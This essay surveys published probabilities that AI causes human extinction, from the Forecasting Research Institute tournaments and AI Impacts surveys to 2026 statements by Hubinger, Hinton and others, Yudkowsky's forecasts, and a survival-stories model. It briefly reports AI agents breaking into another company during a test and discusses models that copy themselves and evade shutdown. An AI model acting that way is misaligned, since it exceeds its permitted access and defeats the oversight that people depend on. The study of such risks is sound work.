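| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI causes extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

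"Extinction" here included any fall in the population below 5,000. If humanity lost power to AI but billions of people survived, that would count as a catastrophe for Carlsmith but not as extinction in this table. This difference in definitions explains part of the gap between 0.38% and the other estimates of these years, but it can't explain why the experts' figure was eight times the superforecasters', since both groups answered the same question.

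They still disagreed this widely after months of discussion. The sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI might use biological weapons or some unknown technology, and might need to succeed only once.

Expectations about when AGI would arrive explain some of the low figures. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, but 1% if somebody built AGI by 2070. A person who gave both answers could not consistently put the chance of AGI by 2070 above 22.5%. AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

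The people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower risks. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth and 0.24% among the top experts, of whom there were only five. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom knew one another and had discussed forecasts for years, so the lower figures may not mean that better judges are less worried. Hadshar also noted that nobody had tested whether superforecasters are accurate about events decades away.

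The table of earlier estimates that accompanies these results shows how easily such figures can be misreported. It lists Fodor's estimate as 0.0005%, a hundred times lower than the figure in Aird's database, probably because someone added a percent sign to the proportion 0.0005. It also presents Carlsmith's 14% for his fourth premise as an estimate of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, but that premise required a trillion dollars of damage. By one estimate he cited, Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion, and it killed far less than a tenth of humanity.

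When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, presumably because they thought other dangers already had more funding. A low published estimate, like the superforecasters', therefore doesn't show that its author opposes spending on the problem.

All these forecasts closed on 31 October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so the forecasts show what the participants thought before most people had used a modern language model.

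### Why Yudkowsky would not name a year

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, had written a long draft report in September 2020 on when AI might transform the world. She estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that could do this, using biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computing power. Her median was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

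Yudkowsky answered in late 2021 with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, much of which consists of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, Moravec predicts human-level AI by about 2010, based on his estimates that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and of when a supercomputer will match it. He says that two tenfold errors would shift the date by only seven years. This is correct if computing power doubles every year, since a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings.

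The real Moravec predicted the hardware very well. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. But the date of AI also depends on how fast people learn to design it and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the hardware, and Yudkowsky argued that ignorance of either of the other two factors was enough to ruin the forecast.

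This argument is strong against a single date but weaker against Cotra, who didn't know how much computing power was necessary and so had spread her probability over many orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky recommended something similar in the same post. He wrote that people who can't find a model that makes narrow predictions should put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty and remember that it describes their own ignorance.

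He declined to do so himself. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". He had held almost the same view in 2008. He conceded, however, that his behaviour seemed to imply a median well before 2050.

He thought the eventual arrival of AGI was much easier to predict than its date. People had foreseen aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. He illustrated this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Someone who knew the law was true would know that the danger was growing, but couldn't predict the year of the disaster without knowing the present minimum.

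Yudkowsky had become much more definite about the outcome. In 2011 he gave only minimum figures, such as "easily larger than 10%", though he later recalled that his estimate in those years was around 50%. In an April 2022 essay about "death with dignity", he treated human extinction as so nearly certain that the most people could do was face it well. Garfinkel summarised his position in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* as a "virtually 100%" chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone.

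A person can consistently be sure that something will happen and unsure when, as everyone is about their own death. But Yudkowsky had dropped some of his earlier caution. In 2008 he tested his confidence about the collider by asking how many statements he could make with equal authority before getting one wrong. By that test, someone who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone must expect only about one in a hundred of their equally confident claims to be wrong. That standard is very hard to meet for claims about a technology nobody has built yet, and it still applies when someone writes "virtually" instead of giving a number.

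### Whether his record should count against him

Garfinkel wrote his essay because Yudkowsky's pessimism was frightening people. He thought readers should study the arguments but give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

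Garfinkel relied partly on Yudkowsky's failed early forecasts about nanotechnology and the Singularity Institute's own AI. He conceded that the nanotechnology forecast was very old but thought it still informative, partly because Yudkowsky had been unusually confident then too that a new technology would soon destroy humanity. He also cited the 2008 debate with Hanson, in which Yudkowsky had described a small team that finds a few deep insights and builds a self-improving AI, "a brain in a box in a basement", without needing much computing power. Garfinkel thought the enormous quantities of computing and data behind recent progress counted against this. He added that Yudkowsky had treated arguments with serious gaps as nearly conclusive.

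Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples to make his point, and that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the essay.

The most forceful reply was that half the examples were more than fifteen years old, from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, and that he had disowned them. The Institute's page that named 2008 or 2010 had also called the date "only a guess". The commenter thought that bringing up such old examples punished Yudkowsky for having written his opinions down, when other people's youthful mistakes had disappeared. Yudkowsky still believed he was right in the later examples, so Garfinkel could argue that he was wrong but could hardly accuse him of hiding a change of mind.

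Someone else answered that disowning a bad prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. That is true, but what the person learned from it also matters. Garfinkel had found no place where Yudkowsky explained what his failed forecasts had taught him about forecasting. The commenter pointed to a passage in the 2021 post on timelines, where Yudkowsky mocks his younger self as "a certain teenaged futurist" who gave 2020 as the most realistic date for AI. He excuses the teenager for giving no probability distribution, because almost nobody did so in 1999. Yudkowsky is admitting an error here, though rather indirectly, and he addresses the form of the forecast more than the overconfidence Garfinkel had in mind.

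The defence that Yudkowsky was offering "only a guess" is more convincing for his AI dates than for nanotechnology, where he had called deliberate misuse a virtual certainty. Still, two or three failed predictions from his youth are a small sample. They give some reason to discount his confidence in 2022, but very little reason to think the risk itself is low.

Another critic argued that Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky on the wrong quality. The critic said that people with original ideas will always have mixed records, while others can avoid mistakes by never claiming anything bold. Since Yudkowsky had identified the problem long before most people, the critic thought readers should take his general view seriously and adjust for his overconfidence. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but replied that originality is different from giving accurate probabilities.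 He added that by 2022 most people in the discussion already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

How far a reader defers can decide the answer. Suppose that she would put the risk at 5% on her own, and that she gives a 20% weight to Yudkowsky's view, taken as 99%. Her estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.99) + (0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.24, or 24%.

With a 5% weight it would be about 10%. Nearly all of the difference comes from her opinion of one man's judgement, which she can't get from any argument about AI.

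The critic doubted that such adjustments changed many practical decisions, because halving an overconfident 90% still leaves a serious risk. A third participant gave pandemic prevention as a counterexample, since it secures humanity's long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy that future anyway. Someone who puts the chance of doom from AI at 50% should value this work half as much as they otherwise would. At 99.99%, the participant's guess at Yudkowsky's view, it would be worth one ten-thousandth as much, and a donor who believed that figure and wanted to protect the long-term future would have almost no reason to fund anything except AI safety.

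## 2023 to 2026: p(doom) in public and caution in official reports

By 2026, well-known researchers were telling newspapers and television audiences how likely they thought AI was to kill everyone. People usually call such an estimate "p(doom)", forum shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Organisations that speak for many people have been slower to give a figure.

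### A warning without a number

The most prominent warning of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, gave no probability. It said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

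The organisers kept the statement short because they thought people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks. Leaving out a number must have helped, since someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both sign. But a legislator reading the list of names could not tell how high each signatory put the risk. The statement's comparison of AI to nuclear war is also loose, since AI was a hundred times as likely to destroy humanity's future by Ord's 2020 estimates.

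### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why months of argument in its tournament had changed so few minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project in which the institute had 22 people spend eight weeks on AI in April and May 2023. That July, Scott Alexander suggested that many of the tournament's participants had been too new to the subject, and too busy with a dozen other questions, to take in the arguments. The smaller project partly tests this, because its participants had only AI to think about.

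Nine superforecasters and two experts made up the sceptical group. The other eleven were experts who worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended some of them, and the rest came through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The median sceptic put in 80 hours of work and the median worried expert 31. These were their median answers:

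| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first answer | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final answer | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

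An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, a future in which billions of people survive under machine rule would not count.

The worried experts lowered their estimates by five percentage points, but often not because of the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six whose estimates fell said it was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

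Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Nor does the date of powerful AI, because both groups thought it very likely to arrive by 2100. If we treat each group's medians as one person's answers and assume that only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, the conditional risks are

0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13% for the sceptics, and 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23% for the worried experts.

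The two groups disagreed about what would happen after that point, including how long AI would take to far exceed human abilities, how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everybody would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from what happens to other animals when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached most continents and the large mammals there died out. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar dispute in 2008 about which past events to compare AI with.

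Much of the gap was about timing. Over a thousand years, and counting outcomes such as AI halving the population or leaving people miserable on average, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried experts 40%. The worried experts placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over ten centuries. As many participants said, nobody can forecast the year 2900 with any confidence, but the answers show that few of the sceptics thought AI harmless. One of them called a 1% risk high. Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

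The institute also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The worried experts would worry slightly less if no such model was found, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet by the participants' own figures, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

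An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how little even a good crux can do. A worried participant at 25% gives some event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities must average out to her present view:

(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%.

So the more likely answer changes her estimate by less than five percentage points. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred will probably still disagree in 2030, unless something happens that neither thought to ask about.

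### Five per cent, then ten

Twenty-two people are too few to show what AI researchers in general think. AI Impacts has surveyed much larger groups, with 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. Researchers answered it in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

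The best-known question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no date and doesn't tell respondents to assume that anyone will build advanced AI. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. In the December 2024 survey the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

The median doubled, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose a number between 5% and 10%. In the later survey, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more when Portfolio combined three versions of the question. In 2023 the share was between a third and a half, depending on the version. The median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half, so a rise of a few percentage points in the share could have been enough to double the median. The mean, which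 is probably a better measure of the change, rose by only about two percentage points.

The spread of estimates matters more than either average. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, pointed out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, some as much as 100%. He concluded that the field couldn't agree on anything, and wondered what a non-expert was supposed to do with the numbers. "Researchers put the risk at 10%" is therefore a poor summary, because many of them would reject that figure.

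To test whether wording affects the answers, AI Impacts used four versions of its question about extinction-like outcomes in the 2023 survey, including one about the overall value of the future. Everyone who finished the survey answered two of them. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. The answers therefore don't depend on one badly chosen phrase.

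Wording affects the dates far more. In the latest survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the equivalent date was 2098. The two dates should be close, since a machine that is better and cheaper at every task could presumably do any job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the difference in the 2023 survey at more than 69 years. If researchers as a group are this inconsistent about their own subject, the steadiness of their answers on extinction is not evidence that they are right.

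The same review repeats, with a caveat about limited data, Armstrong and Sotala's finding that forecasters tend to place advanced AI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern well. The median researcher expected to wait 45 years in 2016 and only 18 in December 2024, so the expected wait fell by 27 years in about eight.

### Who answers, and what they would say unprompted

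AI Impacts invited researchers who had published 2023 papers at six leading AI conferences and journals, using 19,874 email addresses. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people who should not have been invited. Its *FAQ* responds to the charge that sceptics gave up halfway by noting that, in 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page. This completion rate doesn't show what the people who never replied thought. They may have ignored the email because they were busy or because they thought the subject silly. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less.

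Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of a Harvard audience that had come to hear about the danger. Before the event, they answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023. Some of the difference may come from the answer form, which offered ranges instead of a blank space, and from an added remark about AI advancing unimpeded. The audience had also chosen to come, like the one at the Oxford conference of 2008.

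Critics also objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports their view that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea and draws attention from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that instead let researchers name their own worries. A team read and sorted thousands of free answers, and its lead reader found the concerns more varied and more immediate than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern, in what appears to be the same survey.

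The 3% and the 10% are compatible. A researcher may think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about faked videos, which she sees every day. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The open question measures what comes to mind first, which may not be extinction even for someone who puts the risk at 10%. The 3% does count against the impression that AI researchers are constantly afraid of AI.

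*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same question in November 2026. Each model answered five times, with a 90% interval and a short explanation. The models learned from human writing, which includes many articles about the risk of extinction and quite possibly reports of the surveys, so their agreement with the researchers is hardly independent and may do little more than repeat that writing.

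### September 2026

For most of the two years before July 2026, the people who expected disaster seemed to be losing the public argument, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In early September, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

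Coxon gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, a former colleague who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that nobody yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that this was his own view and not the company's.

Other accounts were less accurate. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and says the danger falls "this decade". The article itself correctly names Hubinger alone and gives his actual period of ten years. The summary seems to have combined his number with Coxon's deadline. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about a 4% chance before the end of 2030,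 so the mistake more than doubles the estimate for those years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10% chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* includes both remarks. NDTV reported that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance" and left out his doubts.

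Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade admitted that the group was not representative. It had found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams were over-represented, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

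By then the figure of 10% was everywhere, but it referred to several different things:

| Source of the estimate | Figure | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Hinton | 10%, "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Nanda | at least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | none reported |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | 10% (median) | extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | none |
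| Over 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10% | over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | within five years, without more safeguards |

The last row describes a far smaller disaster. Carlsmith used Hurricane Katrina as a comparison, which did about $170 billion of damage, so an AI failure that did less damage than one hurricane would qualify. A person could accept the last figure without believing that AI will cause extinction. The panel is apparently the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, nearly all with at least two years of work on AI risk. Beard and colleagues had recommended the Delphi method for such questions in 2020. Only nine of the 272 said that they worked for a leading AI company, so the panelists and the people in Palisade's videos mostly work in different places.

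It is hard to say whether employees' estimates deserve extra weight. Employees have seen systems that outsiders have not, but alarming claims can also make a product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Coxon, however, had given up his job, which makes it less likely that he was trying to promote his former employer.

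Not everyone who warned of the risk gave a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He had earlier given a figure of 10%, with no date, and called it "kind of a random number". His new statement is more urgent, but nobody can tell whether he meant 2% or 20%.

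### Whether governments should use the numbers

In July 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They reasoned that insurers can estimate risk from past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction, and no other kind of event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they thought that putting a number on it only makes it look more exact. A forecaster's good record on elections would not help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster is good at judging small chances of unprecedented events. They also held that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that one person's guess is not such a reason.

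The point about judgement is close to Yudkowsky's 2008 rule that numbers should come from numbers, though he and they have very different views of AI. The point is also a strong objection to a law that sets, say, a maximum p(doom) of 1%. No regulator could enforce such a law, because assessors would disagree about whether a company had broken it.

The objection is weaker when rough estimates are used to decide whether the subject deserves attention. A parliament that does nothing about AI has also made a choice, which is sensible only if the risk is small. Under Hanania's article, one commenter argued that the response should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, which is to reduce it by several orders of magnitude. If so, the policy doesn't depend on an exact figure, though it does depend on the risk not being one in a billion, and the disagreement between experts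 matters less than it seems to. The commenter's argument also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since an estimate adds little if the policy would be the same anywhere between 2% and 17%.

Another commenter noticed that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to step in. It would then be a mistake to use their forecasts as a reason for governments not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives strict regulation a 60% chance, and puts the risk at 2% with it and 30% without it. Her overall estimate is

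(0.6 × 0.02) + (0.4 × 0.30) = 0.132, or about 13%.

Legislators deciding whether to regulate need both of her conditional estimates, 2% if they regulate and 30% if they don't, but she will usually give an interviewer the overall figure of 13%. If they then regulate, her estimate falls to 2%, and her critics may say that she had exaggerated. The three worried experts of 2023 who became more hopeful because politicians had started to pay attention were also reasoning that the risk depends on what governments do.

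Researchers who believe in a substantial risk don't all want the same policy. In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Faster and slower got 34% each, and 29% chose the present pace. In the same survey, 51% put the risk of the worst outcomes at 10% or more. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of respondents saw that much risk but didn't choose a slower pace. Some of them may expect AI to prevent other disasters, or doubt that a slowdown would make anyone safer. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% in favour of more work on AI safety.

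Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This followed the summer's incidents, but it was a different survey with a different question, so we can't tell from the two results how many people changed their minds.

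### Estimating doom by elimination

Most published estimates start from a story of how AI could destroy humanity, and critics then call the story speculative. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this round and ask how humanity could survive. The three philosophers find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
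- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

They treat these as layers of safety, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Humanity survives if any one layer holds. To estimate p(doom), a person supposes that the technical plateau has failed and asks how likely a ban is. She then supposes that the ban has failed too, and so on. The product of the four chances of failure is the chance of doom. If each is 50%, that is

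0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Every layer has its own difficulty. The technical plateau has to last despite the money and talent going into AI and the possibility that AI systems will help improve their successors. Even without superintelligence, millions of machines of human ability controlling the economy and weapons might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A ban must last for thousands of years, although every country would gain by breaking it. Aligned goals are hard to count on when humans and machines compete for the same resources and humans plan to keep the machines under control. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

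Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist must be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out any significant risk. This depends on what counts as significant. Someone who gives every layer an 81% chance of holding gets

0.19⁴ ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%,

which is close to the final estimate of the institute's sceptics in 2023. Being 81% sure of something doesn't sound extreme. But the last of these figures must be the chance that oversight works after the science has proved easy, every ban has failed and the machines have turned out hostile. A person who had watched all that happen might not be 81% sure of anything.

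This is also why the layers can't be treated as independent. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is a difficult one, where each layer fails 80% of the time, or an easy one, where each fails 20% of the time. On average every layer still fails half the time, but the chance that all four fail is

(0.5 × 0.8⁴) + (0.5 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.21, or 21%,

more than three times the first answer. A careful person would allow for this by raising her estimate for each later layer as the earlier ones fail. Someone in a hurry would probably write down 50% four times.

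The change of viewpoint is useful because it pushes sceptics to say which layer they are relying on. It has less effect on the arithmetic, because doom still requires four things to go wrong in succession. The objection that multiplying probabilities made Carlsmith's answer too low therefore applies here too.

The result isn't comparable with most figures in the news either. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world in which AI merely holds political power.

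### The language of official bodies

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by a large group of scientists. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described expert views on AI escaping human control in words rather than numbers. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be severe. This is a fair account of a divided field, and the AI Impacts survey shows a similar division, with quartiles of 1% and 25%. But readers can't tell whether the experts who said "modest" and those who said "likely" differed by a factor of two or of fifty.

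The mailing lists' arguments have reached such reports through the academic literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey and a 1960s paper on the first ultraintelligent machine by I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted in 1993. It also cites a paper on the causes and likelihood of human extinction by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had studied failed AI predictions with Armstrong and Sotala.

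Bengio uses the same kind of language with legislators. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that it was "not acceptable" to deploy models that could be used against people or evade human control, and that such models were "on the horizon". A committee can act on this warning without settling whose percentage is right, but the warning is no help in deciding how much the country should spend.

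Companies have another reason to describe risk in words, because investors and courts may hold them to a number. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reported in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that Anthropic planned to tell possible buyers of its shares that advanced AI might create "catastrophic or existential risks". The article gives no source for this, so it needs confirmation. Such a warning protects the company whether the risk is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

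After his remark about the next decade, Hubinger said that the risk from the models then available was low. He was not contradicting himself, because today's models are much weaker than the ones he fears. "Low" is harder to interpret when someone applies it to one release after another, though. Suppose it means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe for each new model, and that the whole industry releases fifty such models a year. Over ten years, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

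1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or 39%.

If each model carried a risk of one in a million, the total would be 0.05%. Either risk could be called "low" in a report on a single product, and a regulator would need a number to know which one the company meant.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky had moved from giving minimum figures in 2011 to near-certainty in 2022. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. International Business Times wrote that Yudkowsky "rejects a polite percentage".

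The book gives several reasons. It argues that nothing stops AI at the human level, and that the goals developers try to train into a system will not be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. It also argues that engineers can't read a neural network's plans, because developers grow these networks instead of designing them. The last reason is newer than the others. In 2001 Yudkowsky was writing design features for a Friendly AI that programmers would build deliberately, and by 2025 he was describing machines that nobody had designed in that sense.

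The claim in the title is conditional, which makes p(doom) an awkward measure of what the two men believe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone thinks superhuman AI is 95% likely to kill everyone if it is built with present methods, and 80% likely to be built that way. Her p(doom) is 76%, ignoring other routes to disaster. If governments then agree on a treaty that reduces the 80% to 20%, her p(doom) falls to 19%. An interviewer who heard only that figure might take her for a moderate, although she still thinks that superhuman AI built with present methods is 95% likely to kill everyone.

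The condition is also the part that governments can change. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that if a country broke international limits on computing power, others should be willing to destroy its data centres by air strike. Few people would accept that for a risk of one in a thousand, but it is at least arguable at 95% if one believes that the strike would work and would not start a nuclear war.

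A reader judging the proposal needs to know roughly how sure Yudkowsky is, and the book's title makes clear that he is very sure. But she can't infer from the title how sure she should be herself. The book's conclusion rests on claims about how goals form in machines that nobody has built, and the worried experts of 2023, who had heard such arguments for years, still gave humanity about an 80% chance of reaching 2100.
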